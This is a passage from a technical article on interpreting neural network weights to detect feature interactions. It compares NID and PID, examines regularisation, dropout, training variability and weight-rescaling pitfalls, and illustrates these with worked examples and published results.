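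They also remark that the procedure amounts to building maximum spanning trees with Kruskal's algorithm. A spanning tree connects all the units of a network without loops, and a maximum spanning tree has the largest possible total weight. Kruskal's algorithm goes through the connections from strongest to weakest and keeps each one that joins two separate parts. In the finished tree, the weakest link on the path between any two units is as strong as possible, which is why weakest links determine births and deaths in PID.

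The comparison is imperfect because a tree ignores the direction of the connections. If x1 also had a large weight into h3, the tree could connect x4 to the output by a path that goes up to h3, down to x1 and up again through h1, even though no signal can travel that way. The paper's formal definition of a connected set has the same flaw. The mask matrices avoid it because they count only upward paths.

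The thresholds are not strictly necessary. *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) uses dynamic programming to find the strongest weakest link of any path between each input and each output. A similar pass gives q_j for every unit. Sorting each first-layer unit's incoming weights then gives all its births and deaths.

### How the ranking differs from NID's

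At a first-layer unit, PID and NID both consider the inputs with the largest weights, but PID subtracts the next largest weight from the smallest weight in the set. Suppose a unit has weights of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 from x1 to x4, and its weakest link to the output is 1.0. NID multiplies the unit's influence by 0.9 for {1,2} and by 0.8 for {1,2,3}, so the pair ranks first. PID gives the pair 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and the triple 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Under PID, a triple can therefore outrank its pairs at a single unit, whereas under NID this takes several units in which different pairs have the largest weights. In theory, this makes PID better suited to high-order interactions.

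PID does not help with x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3, the function for which NID often reports a false triple. If a unit receives the three inputs with equal weights, they all join at once, and the triple forms without any of the pairs forming.

Liu and colleagues argue that PID accounts for connections throughout the network, while NID loses some of the information in the later layers. This advantage is doubtful for sets generated at the first layer, because PID, like NID, reduces everything above a unit to one number. PID's number depends on a single path, whereas NID sums over all paths.

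Because PID can generate candidates at a chosen layer, it can find interactions that NID misses. In the small "and" network, where x1 and x2 meet only at the second-layer unit g, NID gives {1,2} a score of zero, but PID finds the pair if it generates candidates at the second layer. However, using the second layer also mixes more inputs together. In the example network, {1,2} and {3,4} still rank first and second there, with gaps of 0.40 and 0.20, but x3 and x4 join {1,2} together at g1, which creates the false set {1,2,3,4} with a birth at 0.10. With its death set at zero, this set would rank third.

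PID also compares weights from different layers directly, so its scores depend on the layers' relative scales, and rescaling a hidden unit can change them. Suppose the two weights into y were twenty times smaller because someone measured the output in larger units. The weakest link between each first-layer unit and the output would then be 0.05, so even the weights of 0.1 would be added before the unit was connected to the output. PID would detect no pairs, and the three triples would tie for first place. NID's ranking would not change. Girrbach and colleagues standardise each layer's weights by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, partly because one very large weight can make all the others look small. PID only divides by the largest weight in the network, which doesn't correct the imbalance between layers.

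### What the stability theorem covers

If a few more rounds of training reshuffled the ranking, an analyst could not tell which ranking to believe. Liu and colleagues therefore prove that small changes to the weights cause only small changes to the scores. For two networks with the same architecture, let δ be the largest difference between corresponding weights after division by the largest weight. The scores of every set that PID finds in both networks differ by at most Cδ. The proof gives C = 6pN, where N is now the number of units in the chosen layer.

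In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Detecting Interactions from Neural Networks via Topological Analysis* (2020), one reviewer objected that the theorem does not cover sets found in only one network. For example, one network might give {1,2,3} and a slightly different one {1,2,3,4}. In response, the final paper states that a set can vanish only if δ is at least half its gap. For {1,2} to vanish in the example network, some weight would have to change by at least 0.225 on the scale from 0 to 1.

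The formula for the gap leads to the same conclusion. Changing every weight by at most δ changes each of the formula's two terms by at most δ, so the gap changes by at most 2δ, even if the set disappears. So if PID finds a set in only one of two similar networks, the set's gap in that network must be small.

The guarantee still doesn't cover two networks trained from different random starting weights, which may differ greatly even if they predict equally well. The constant is also large. With p = 2 and 64 first-layer units, C is 768, so a δ of 0.01 allows a difference of 7.68. When Liu and colleagues randomly perturbed the weights of such a network, the interaction strength changed by about 0.09 at δ = 0.001. The change grew to 0.16 at δ = 0.01, 0.20 at δ = 0.1 and 0.33 at δ = 1.

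The smallest perturbation produced more than a quarter of the change caused by one a thousand times larger. This is within the theorem's limit, but it only weakly supports the claim that PID is insensitive to small changes.

The same reviewer called the topological label an overstatement. Liu and colleagues concede that a part of a network that connects some inputs to the output is not a standard object in topology, so many of the field's theoretical results do not apply to it.

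### Results on pairs

Liu and colleagues compared PID with NID on the ten artificial functions that Tsang and colleagues had used, applying both methods to the same trained networks. They ran ten trials per function and dropped the trials with the highest and lowest AUC. They calculated a pair's PID score by adding up the scores of all candidate sets containing it.

The average AUC was 0.957 for PID (standard deviation 0.062) and 0.951 for NID (0.070). These deviations match the spread of the ten functions' averages, so they mostly reflect how much the functions differ in difficulty. PID was ahead on seven functions, tied on two and slightly behind on one. Its largest lead was on F2, where it scored 0.804 to NID's 0.776, with standard deviations between trials of 0.057 and 0.043. Because both methods used the same networks, the difference within each trial would be a better basis for comparing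 them than these separate deviations.

PID's advantage on pairs looks fairly consistent but very small. The choice of network seems to matter more, since NID averaged 0.92 on the same functions in Tsang and colleagues' earlier experiments. Both methods are also sensitive to the penalty on large weights during training. Additive Groves did better than PID on some functions, including F2, where it reached 0.88.

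Liu and colleagues suggest that PID and NID gave such similar results because the later layers mattered little in this setting. An experiment by Girrbach and colleagues fits that explanation. They trained networks to classify small images, shuffled the weights within each layer and recalculated neural persistence. Shuffling made a significant difference in 60 of 72 tests on the first layer and in none on the later layers. Neural persistence does not follow paths through the network, so this is only indirect evidence about PID.

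The AUC test covers only pairs, so it also leaves PID's main theoretical advantage untested. Girrbach and colleagues' deep graph persistence is a special case of PID's connectivity, but they used it to detect corrupted images. There appear to be no independent tests of the sets that PID finds.

### Detected sets as new inputs for random forests

For real data, Liu and colleagues checked whether the detected sets improve another model's predictions. They took each method's top ten sets and turned each set into a new input with one category for every combination of its members' values. They then trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the original and new inputs together. The table gives the AUC for the forests' predictions, with standard deviations:

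| Dataset | Original inputs | With NID's sets | With PID's sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon employee access | 0.838 ± 0.005 | 0.832 ± 0.030 | 0.846 ± 0.008 |
| Higgs boson | 0.742 ± 0.002 | 0.742 ± 0.002 | 0.742 ± 0.002 |
| Credit cards | 0.956 ± 0.039 | 0.961 ± 0.033 | 0.963 ± 0.035 |
| Spam | 0.968 ± 0.009 | 0.972 ± 0.007 | 0.974 ± 0.006 |
| Diabetes | 0.808 ± 0.033 | 0.804 ± 0.034 | 0.810 ± 0.035 |

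PID has the highest average on four datasets and ties with NID on the Higgs data, but most of the gains are well within the deviations. The clearest gain is on the Amazon data, where the improvement over the original inputs is about as large as PID's deviation. Even there, PID and NID ranked the same four sets at the top in the same order. On the diabetes data, ten random sets reached an AUC of 0.808, almost as high as PID's sets. As with the additive models used to test NID, better predictions would not prove that a set is an interaction.

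### Sets of pixels

Liu and colleagues also applied PID to image classifiers, in an experiment they call exploratory. Because an object can appear anywhere in an image, a fixed list of interacting pixels would mean little, so they looked for the sets of pixels behind the prediction for one image at a time. This local version replaces each weight with its absolute value times the activity of the lower unit, which removes paths through inactive ReLU units. The change partly answers another NeurIPS reviewer, who objected that PID does not account for blocked paths, though the ordinary version still does not.

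The classifiers were small convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. To build the masks, Liu and colleagues rewrote each convolution as one large weight matrix. They then scored each pixel by the total strength of the sets containing it and displayed the scores as a heat map. For an image of an ankle boot, the highlighted pixels roughly traced the boot's outline.

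This kind of heat map cannot show which pixels act together, because it reduces all the sets to one number per pixel. Pixels that contribute separately could produce the same outline. The reviewers noted that there was no quantitative test, and the NeurIPS meta-reviewer encouraged Liu and colleagues to discuss whether PID can explain convolutional networks.

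## How training decides what the weights show

NID and PID can only score the weights that training produces, and very different weights can give the same predictions. Suppose the first layer of the example network had two more units, both computing ReLU(x1 + x4), connected to g1 with weights of 1 and −1. The two would cancel inside g1, so the output would stay the same for every input. But NID uses absolute values, so it would give each unit an influence of 1 and the pair {1,4} a score of 2.0. That pair, which was not a candidate before, would now rank second, far above {3,4} with 0.64.

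Shrinking these two units together leaves the predictions unchanged, so minimizing the prediction error alone does not favor removing them. Adding a penalty on the size of the weights does, because shrinking the units lowers that penalty.

### What each penalty does to paths

The two most common penalties are L1, which adds λ Σ|w| to the error, and L2, which adds λ Σw², where the sums run over the weights and λ sets the penalty's strength. Under L1, reducing a weight by 0.01 always lowers the penalty by 0.01λ, so weights that contribute little to the fit go to zero. Under L2, the same reduction lowers the penalty by about 0.04λ for a weight of 2 but only about 0.002λ for a weight of 0.1. L2 therefore mainly shrinks large weights and leaves many small ones nonzero.

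L1 also favours a few strong paths over many weak ones. In a network with one hidden layer, a path with two weights of 1 has a product of 1. Four paths with two weights of 0.5 each have products that also sum to 1. Without the factor λ, the L1 penalty is 2 for the single path and 4 for the four paths, while the L2 penalty is 2 in both cases.

Both penalties also limit how a hidden unit can be rescaled, which matters for PID and the plain trace. The L1 penalty is lowest when a unit's incoming and outgoing weights have the same absolute total. For h1 in the example network, these totals are 3.6 and 1.6. Multiplying the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by 2/3 brings both totals to 2.4. Under L2, the best factor for h1 would be 0.78, so the choice of penalty can still affect methods that compare weights across layers.

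The group lasso penalizes the sum of the lengths √(Σw²) of groups of weights, which tends to set whole groups to zero. It can remove an input and every path from it if one group contains all the weights from that input into the first hidden layer. It can also remove a hidden unit and the candidate sets that come from it if one group contains all the weights into that unit. The sparse group lasso adds an L1 penalty on individual weights, so it can also remove single connections.

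Tsang and colleagues compared these penalties on their ten artificial functions, with 100,000 cases for each. They raised each penalty from zero until the network began to underfit. NID's average AUC for pairs was 0.94 with L1 and with L2, and between 0.93 and 0.95 with the four group penalties. These differences are no larger than the variation between trials. The functions were also a poor test of penalties that remove inputs, because nine of the ten depend on at least nine of their ten inputs. Since every network had a penalty, the comparison doesn't show how well NID would do without one.

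### Too strong a penalty

The strength of the penalty matters more than its type. Liu and colleagues trained networks on the same functions with two strengths of L1, one ten times the other, and measured the AUC for pairs:

| L1 strength | NID, average | PID, average | NID, F6 | PID, F6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.951 | 0.957 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 0.0005 | 0.876 | 0.885 | 0.740 | 0.769 |

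The stronger penalty raised the limit on the networks' test error from 0.003 to 0.01, which Liu and colleagues call worse but acceptable. An analyst who looked only at the error might have accepted these networks. Liu and colleagues also describe PID as more resilient to the change, but its average fell by 0.072 and NID's by 0.075, a very small difference. Network size had little effect on either method across the four architectures they tried, which had between 64 and 256 units in the first layer.

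### Dropout and high-order interactions

Dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting, sets a random share of the inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step. Tsang and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it made their networks predict much worse. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2020) offers a likely reason. If dropout removes each input with probability p, all k inputs in an interaction survive with probability (1 − p)^k. The average signal from a product of k inputs shrinks by this factor. At p = 0.5, a four-way product keeps only a sixteenth of its strength, while a main effect keeps half.

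They tested the idea by adding k random inputs to a text classification task, along with a new class that was correct only when all k inputs exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 with one added input to 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. L2 regularization had only a modest effect on high-order interactions, and at strengths above 0.2 the networks learned only a constant.

Networks trained with little or no dropout on 1,500 artificial cases with 25 inputs overfitted heavily by learning high-order interactions that did not exist. Dropout suppresses these false interactions, but it also weakens the real ones. A list of traced interactions that contains only pairs may therefore reflect the dropout rate as much as the data.

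### Separate networks for main effects

Main effects can also produce false interactions. In the function F2, for example, x4 appears only in the term arcsin(0.5x4). A first-layer unit that helps fit this term has a large weight from x4. If the unit also has a large weight from x1, NID gives {1,4} a high score even though the two inputs do not interact.

Tsang and colleagues tried to prevent this with an architecture they call MLP-M. It gives each input a small network of its own, with three hidden layers of 10 units, and adds the outputs of these networks to the output of the main one. The L1 penalty applies only to the main network, so training can fit a main effect at a lower cost in the small network. NID then reads only the main network. This changed the AUC for pairs as follows:

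| Function | Plain network | With one-input networks |
|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| F4 | 0.85 | 0.996 |
| F6 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Average of all ten | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Average without F6 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

F2 and F4 both contain main effects that the plain network mixed with other inputs. F6 contains the three-way interaction √(x8² + x9² + x10²), which the one-input networks could imitate. If x10 is 1 and the other two are small, the term is close to 1 + ½x8² + ½x9². By symmetry, whenever at least one of the three inputs is near 1 or −1, the term is roughly

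c + ½x8² + ½x9² + ½x10²,

where c is a constant. This is a sum of three parabolas, each of which depends on one input. With c = 0.5 and inputs of 1, 1 and 0, it gives 1.5, while the true value is 1.41. The imitation fails when all three inputs are near zero, but only 6.5 percent of the cases lie within 0.5 of that point. When Tsang and colleagues plotted the one-input networks for x8, x9 and x10, they found the expected parabolas.

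The square root in F6, which contains the interaction {8,9,10}, has a standard deviation of about 0.28, compared with about 3.2 for the term that contains x3 and x4. A network can therefore miss the interaction almost entirely and still predict F6 well. No method could then recover {8,9,10} from the weights, because the network has barely learned it.

Liu and colleagues found the same false main effects in plain networks, which have no one-input networks, when training used the stronger L1 penalty. This explains the drop on F6. With the weaker penalty, plain networks handled some main effects well. For example, in a network trained on F3, only a few first-layer units had large weights from x9 and x10, the two inputs that have only main effects.

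### Training units to read few inputs

A hidden unit entangles two interactions if it combines all the inputs of both. In the earlier test on x1x2 + x3x4, nearly every second-layer unit that captured either pair combined all four inputs. Tsang, Liu and colleagues designed *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)* (2018) to prevent entanglement during training rather than undo it afterwards.

NIT divides the network above the inputs into separate small networks, called blocks, and adds their outputs together. The experiments use 20 blocks. Each input has a gate into each block, and if the gate is closed, all the weights from that input into the block are zero. By the proposition about shared hidden units, inputs can interact only if at least one block has open gates for all of them. The highest order of interaction a block can produce is therefore the number of its open gates.

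The penalty acts on this number:

max(k_max − K, 0) + λ k_avg,

where k_max is the largest number of open gates in any block, k_avg is the average over the blocks that have at least one, and K is a limit that the analyst chooses. The first term is zero once every block is within the limit. The second favours smaller sets even below the limit.

In its reduced form, the example network needs three blocks, with the inputs {1,2,3}, {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}. With K = 2, the penalty for these blocks is 1 + 3λ. Closing the gates for the three weights of 0.1 leaves {1,2}, {3,4} and {2,4}, which lowers the penalty to 2λ. The smaller model is slightly less accurate, but its sets no longer include inputs with tiny weights.

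A count of open gates jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful gradient for training. NIT therefore uses a smooth approximation, with random gates that are nearly always close to open or closed. Training then has two phases:

1. The weights and gates train together under the penalty until no block exceeds K and the largest order has stabilised.
2. The gates stay fixed, the penalty is switched off, and only the weights continue to train. If the first phase got stuck in a poor solution, the weights can start again from random values.

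On x1x2 + x3x4, NIT separated the two pairs completely and predicted about as well as an ordinary network. On real data, the order limit cost little accuracy. The first two rows of the table give prediction errors, where lower is better, and the last two give the AUC for predictions:

| Task | No interactions | NIT, lowest K tested | NIT, highest K tested | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
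| California house prices | 0.506 | 0.448 (K = 2) | 0.43 (K = 4) | 0.445 |
| Hourly bicycle rentals | 0.55 | 0.31 (K = 2) | 0.240 (K = 4) | 0.22 |
| Return to intensive care | 0.75 | 0.76 (K = 2) | 0.77 (K = 6) | 0.771 |
| Images of cats or deer | 0.829 | 0.849 (K = 10) | 0.860 (K = 20) | 0.860 |

Pairs were enough for house prices, as they were in the NID experiments. For bicycle rentals, pairs closed about 73 percent of the gap between the model without interactions and the ordinary network, and sets of up to four closed 94 percent. This is fairly good evidence that higher-order interactions help predict rentals. For intensive care, the gap is only about twice the variation between test runs, so there was little for interactions to explain.

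These results concern prediction rather than interaction detection. Open gates allow a block's inputs to interact, but the block may still only add them. Several blocks can also learn the same set of inputs. Tsang, Liu and colleagues warn that training may not find the correct interactions, and they leave making NIT a competitive detection method to future work.

### Networks wired from known biology

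Researchers can also decide, before training, which inputs can connect to the same hidden unit. Verplaetse, Passemiers and colleagues (2023), in *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects*, did this for inflammatory bowel disease, using genetic data from 3,318 patients and 480 controls. For each of 23,177 genes, they counted a person's variants by type, and a small network shared by all the genes turned these counts into one number. Each gene then connected to a single hidden unit representing a KEGG pathway that contains it. About two thirds of the genes had no known pathway, so they all connected to one extra unit.

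This wiring limits the interactions that the network can express. The network only adds the outputs of different units, so genes connected to different units cannot interact. Genes connected to the same unit can make each other's effects larger or smaller, which geneticists call positive or negative epistasis. They cannot reverse each other's effects, because the unit applies the hyperbolic tangent, which always rises with its argument.

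The network therefore can't express reciprocal sign epistasis, in which two variants each raise the risk alone but lower it together. That requires at least two shared units. For inputs of 0 or 1, the function

ReLU(x1 + x2) − 3 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

equals 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and −1 when both are 1.

Verplaetse and colleagues compared several designs by how well they separated patients from controls:

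| Model | Interactions between genes | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on single variants | none | 0.728 |
| Pathway network without nonlinear functions | none | 0.717 |
| Genes connected directly to the output | none | 0.753 |
| One pathway per gene | within a pathway, no reversals | 0.758 |
| All known pathways per gene | within pathways, some reversals | 0.756 |
| Fully connected hidden layer | any | 0.743 |

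They conclude that positive and negative epistasis play a role in the disease, and that reciprocal sign epistasis is either absent or undetectable with this much data. The first conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the model that connects genes directly to the output scored 0.753 without allowing any interactions between genes. The pathway units added only 0.005, less than the variation between test runs. Most of the improvement over the linear models must therefore come from nonlinear effects within single genes.

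The pathway labels did not improve prediction either. When Verplaetse and colleagues connected each gene to a randomly chosen unit, the AUC was 0.759. Good predictions from a pathway network are therefore not evidence that the genes in a pathway interact. Networks that learned their connections during training, including one with a strong L1 penalty, did worse than those with random connections. Verplaetse and colleagues suspect that learning the connections gave these networks another way to fit noise. If so, the connections that remain after an L1 penalty may not reliably indicate interactions when there are far more genes than people.

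### How much the results change between runs

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Apparently no one has published a measurement of how many traced sets two such networks share. The trials on artificial functions are partial evidence of how much the results vary. With plain networks, the standard deviation of NID's AUC for pairs was only 0.002 on F3 but 0.067 on F4 and F6. Even if the AUC were stable, the sets might not be, because two runs could produce different errors but the same AUC.

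Networks wired from biology give more direct evidence, because their named units can be compared between runs. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET, one such network that uses mutations to predict whether a prostate cancer has spread, 50 times. Its accuracy and the importance scores of many units stayed about the same, but the scores of other units changed considerably. In two of its six layers, the most important unit of the published network ranked second in the retrained ones. In a second model, DTox, the correlation between the scores of two runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98. These scores measure the importance of single units, not sets, but a trace that starts from the most important units would be just as unstable.

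Some of this variation may come from differences in the weights that don't change the function, as with the two cancelling units added to the example network. But equally accurate networks can also compute different functions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set* that the importance of an interaction can vary greatly between models of similar accuracy. Even a perfect method for reading weights would then give different results for such networks.

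One remedy is to train several networks and average the results. The comparison should use sets of inputs, because the same hidden unit may appear in a different position in each run. NID and PID already add up a set's scores over all hidden units, so the order does not affect them. But a few networks may not be enough. Liu, Duan and colleagues averaged over five networks in their study of gene expression, and three repetitions still supported different positions in the genome. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* lists dropout as a common way to stabilise biologically wired networks, but dropout also weakens high-order interactions.

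Averaging cannot remove errors that every run shares. Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained P-NET after randomly shuffling the patients' outcomes, which left nothing real to learn. Some units still received high scores in every run, mainly because many paths led through them. The scores from shuffled and real outcomes had a correlation of 0.48. Esser-Skala and Fortelny therefore subtracted the shuffled scores from the real ones. AR, a gene with a well-established role in prostate cancer, kept a high score, while the score of TP53, a gene involved in many processes, became negative.

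They also trained the network on four different cancers. The correction lowered the correlations between the cancers' scores from a range of 0.55 to 0.83 to a range of −0.02 to 0.47, so much of the original agreement came from the wiring. The same control would work for traced sets. An analyst could retrain the network on shuffled outcomes and discard any set that scores as highly on the shuffled data as on the real data.

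## When large weights do not mean an interaction

Retraining on shuffled outcomes exposes input sets that come from a network's wiring. It does not solve the more basic problem that many different choices of weights can produce the same function. Some choices give large weights to inputs that do not interact, and others make a real interaction look small.

### Rescaling a hidden unit

In the example network, we can multiply the weights into h2 by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10 without changing y for any input. The incoming weights become 1, 0, 10 and 8, and the outgoing weights become 0.02 to g1 and 0.1 to g2. Because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive c, h2 now returns ten times its former value, which the next layer multiplies by a tenth of the former weight. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives a line-by-line proof that includes the bias, which is multiplied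 by the same factor as the incoming weights.

The methods now disagree about {3,4}:

| Method | Original network | After rescaling h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest-weight trace from g2 | {3,4}, through h2 | {2,4}, through h3 |
| PID, gap for {3,4} | 0.5 | set never forms |
| NID, score for {3,4} | 0.64 | 0.64 |

From g2, the trace now goes back to h3, whose weight of 0.5 is the largest. In PID, h2 connects to the output only once the threshold falls to 0.1. By then x1, with its new weight of 1, has already joined x3 and x4 at h2, so {1,3,4} appears without {3,4} forming first. Smaller factors can cause both errors. The trace changes once the factor exceeds 2, and PID stops finding {3,4} at about 3.2.

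PID's stability theorem does not apply here, because it covers only small changes to the weights. Each weight is divided by the largest one, which is now 10 instead of 2, so the connection from x1 to h1 falls from 1.0 to 0.2. That is a change of 0.8, and the theorem covers {3,4} only for changes below 0.125.

Rank projection trees have the same weakness as the trace, since rescaling h2 makes h3 the top-ranked unit below g2. Rescaling changes which hidden units the tree includes, but not which inputs it selects at a given first-layer unit, because all of that unit's incoming weights change by the same factor. The schizophrenia networks of Warrell and colleagues don't have this problem because they used sigmoid functions, which do not satisfy the equation above. Their cancer networks used either ReLU or an exponential function, so some of those trees may depend on the scale of the units.

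### Why path products survive

Every path through h2 contains one weight into the unit and one weight out of it, so the factors of 10 and 1/10 cancel. The product along the path from y through g2 and h2 to x3 was 0.6 × 1.0 × 1.0 = 0.6, and is now 0.6 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.6. NID's scores are sums of such products, so they don't change either. Tsang and colleagues mention this property in one sentence, calling the score "agnostic to scaling ambiguity".

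The clearest experimental evidence that rescaling matters comes from pruning, the removal of a network's least important weights. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, compared two ways of pruning an image classifier. One removes the smallest weights. The other removes the weights with the smallest path magnitude, which is calculated by multiplying the weights along each path that uses a given weight, then adding up the absolute values of these products. The two methods gave the same accuracy when they removed between 10 and 80 percent of the weights. But after random rescalings of the trained network, which did not affect its predictions, the first method removed different weights and accuracy dropped sharply, while the second removed the same weights as before.

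Path magnitudes would also fix the trace. In the example network, the connection from h2 to g2 has a path magnitude of 0.6 × 1.0 × (0.1 + 1.0 + 0.8) = 1.14, and the connection from h3 to g2 has 0.45. Rescaling changes neither value, so a trace that follows path magnitudes always goes from g2 to h2 and finds {3,4}. PID would also recover the pair if it used path magnitudes as connection strengths, with gaps of 2.18 for {1,2} and 0.56 for {3,4}. No published test of either variant appears to exist. The extra computation is small. Gonon and colleagues calculated all the path magnitudes in a network with 12 million weights in 32 milliseconds.

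### Choosing a standard scale

Another remedy is to bring every network to a standard scale before reading its weights. Gonon and colleagues define one such scale, in which the absolute values of each hidden unit's incoming weights sum to 1. Starting at the first layer, the procedure divides each hidden unit's incoming weights by the sum of their absolute values and multiplies its outgoing weights by the same number. This makes all rescaled copies of a network identical. In the example network, the trace again finds {1,2} and {3,4}, and so does PID.

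The choice of standard still affects the scores. On this scale, PID gives {1,2} a gap of 0.39 and {3,4} a gap of 0.37, almost a tie, although NID scores the first pair nearly four times as high as the second. The links above h1 and h2 are now stronger than the weights that determine the gaps, so a unit's influence on the output no longer affects the gap. Garson's formula has the same fault when the output weight cancels.

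*Equi-normalization of Neural Networks* (2019) instead balances the sizes of the weights throughout the network while preserving its function. A weight penalty during training has a similar effect. The weights into and out of h2 add 3.1 to the L1 penalty in the original network and 19.12 after the rescaling, so a penalized network is unlikely to contain such an extreme unit. Standardizing whole layers, as Girrbach and colleagues do for neural persistence, would not help the trace because it changes all the weights between two layers in the same way. The connection from h3 would still be the largest into g2.

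Without a penalty, training does not correct the imbalance. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) explain in *Path-conditioned training* that two rescaled copies of a network generally develop differently with further training. Rescaling h2 makes the gradient of the error a tenth as large for its incoming weights and ten times as large for its outgoing weights. Relative to their size, the incoming weights therefore change 100 times more slowly than in the original network, and the outgoing weights 100 times faster. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves the general result for ReLU networks without normalization layers.

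If the training steps are very small, the sum of a unit's squared incoming weights and bias, minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights, stays constant during training. For h2, this difference is 1.65 − 1.04 = 0.61 in the original network and about 165 in the rescaled one. A unit that starts out unbalanced therefore stays unbalanced, and its scale depends on the random starting weights as well as the data.

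Normalization layers create a problem for NID too. Batch normalization, for example, divides the sum inside each unit by that sum's standard deviation over the training data. If the incoming weights grow tenfold, so does the standard deviation, and the unit's output stays the same. The outgoing weights don't need to change to compensate, so NID's scores at that unit grow tenfold. Dividing the incoming weights by the standard deviation before scoring them corrects this.

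The same symmetry has also undermined measures of how flat the error is around a trained network, according to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023).

### Units that cancel

Two hidden units can each combine x1 and x2 under a ReLU and still add up to a function without an interaction:

ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2) = x1 + x2.

If x1 + x2 is positive, the first unit returns the sum and the second returns zero. If the sum is negative, the second unit returns its absolute value, and the minus sign restores the original sum. NID gives each unit an influence of 1 and a smallest weight of 1, so {1,2} scores 2. PID gives the pair the same score, and a trace from either unit also finds it.

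Tsang and colleagues discuss this example with arbitrary weights. They reply that random fluctuations make it "highly unlikely in practice" that the weights of the two units match exactly. That is true, but an approximate match is enough to mislead the methods. Suppose the second unit has an output weight of −c instead of −1. Since ReLU(z) is half of z plus half of its absolute value, the function becomes

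½(1 + c)(x1 + x2) + ½(1 − c)|x1 + x2|.

Only the second term contains an interaction. Its strength can be measured as Tsang and colleagues do for a single unit, by the coefficient of x1x2 in the best quadratic fit for inputs between −1 and 1:

| c | NID score | Coefficient of x1x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 |

NID's score doubles as the interaction disappears. A near match is also quite plausible, because a pair of ReLUs with opposite signs can pass on a quantity that may be positive or negative, which a single ReLU with no bias cannot do.

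Adding up the units' signed coefficients gives the correct total in every row, but it can hide real interactions. In ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the coefficients are 0.6 and −0.6, which add up to zero. The function equals x1 plus the larger of |x1| and |x2|, and the second term is an interaction. When x1 goes from 0 to 1, that term rises from 0 to 1 if x2 is 0, but stays at 1 if x2 is 1.

### Units that never switch

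A ReLU creates an interaction only if it is on for some inputs and off for others. If x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, the sum inside ReLU(x1 + x2 + 10) lies between 8 and 12, so the unit is always on and returns x1 + x2 + 10. With an output weight of 1, NID still gives {1,2} a score of 1, and PID and the trace also report the pair, because none of these methods uses the bias or the data.

A smaller bias weakens the interaction without removing it. The table again uses the coefficient of x1x2 in the best quadratic fit, with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1:

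| Bias | Share of cases with the unit off | Coefficient of x1x2 | NID score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.60 | 1 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.21 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3% | 0.04 | 1 |
| 2 or more | 0% | 0 | 1 |

Negative biases give the same coefficients, but the unit is mostly off instead of mostly on. A unit with a bias of −2 or less is always off, so it contributes nothing. A penalty removes such units over time because their weights no longer reduce the error.

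Units that are always on can be useful, and using them may even reduce the weight penalty. The table compares the L1 penalties, without the factor λ, of several ways to compute x1 + x2 with one hidden layer. It assumes that the penalty excludes biases and that each unit is scaled to minimise its penalty. The L2 penalties equal the L1 penalties.

| Way to compute x1 + x2 | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One shared unit that is always on, ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2) − 2 | 2.83 |
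| Two separate units that are always on, ReLU(x1 + 1) + ReLU(x2 + 1) − 2 | 4.00 |
| A shared pair with opposite signs | 5.66 |
| Two separate pairs with opposite signs | 8.00 |

Sharing hidden units gives a smaller weight penalty in both cases because the two inputs use the same output weights. The network with the smallest penalty is one in which NID detects an interaction between two inputs that have only main effects. This may partly explain why Tsang and colleagues got better results on some functions when they used separate, unpenalized networks for main effects. However, training does not always find the network with the smallest penalty. Liu and colleagues' F3 network mostly kept x9, which has only a linear main effect, separate from the other inputs.

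The weights and bias of a first-layer unit can show that it never switches. If all inputs lie between −1 and 1, a unit can switch only if the absolute value of its bias is smaller than the sum of its absolute incoming weights. For ReLU(x1 + x2 + 10), the bias is 10 and the sum is 2, so the analyst can discard the unit's candidates. Counting how often each unit is on in the real data is a stricter test, since extreme input combinations may never occur, and it also works in later layers. In the example network, g1 and g2 are never off, which explains why PID finds the false set {1,2,3,4} when it generates candidates there.

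The single-case version of PID, which multiplies weights by activity, solves only half of this problem. It drops units that are off, but a unit that is always on usually has high activity, which makes its outgoing connections look stronger.

### Units of measurement

The size of a weight also depends on the units of its input. Suppose x1 in the example network is a length, and we convert it from metres to centimetres. Its values become 100 times larger, so its weights must become 100 times smaller for the predictions to stay the same. Its weight into h1 falls from 2.0 to 0.02, below x3's weight of 0.1.

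NID now gives:

| Set | Score with x1 in metres | Score with x1 in centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 2.34 | not a candidate |
| {3,4} | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| {2,3} | not a candidate | 0.156 |
| {1,2,3} | 0.156 | 0.031 |

The list no longer includes the strongest interaction in the network. The trace from h1 also reports {2,3}. Path products do not help, because the conversion changes an input and not a hidden unit. No other weight on a path from x1 compensates for the change, so the product along x1's strongest path drops from 3.0 to 0.03.

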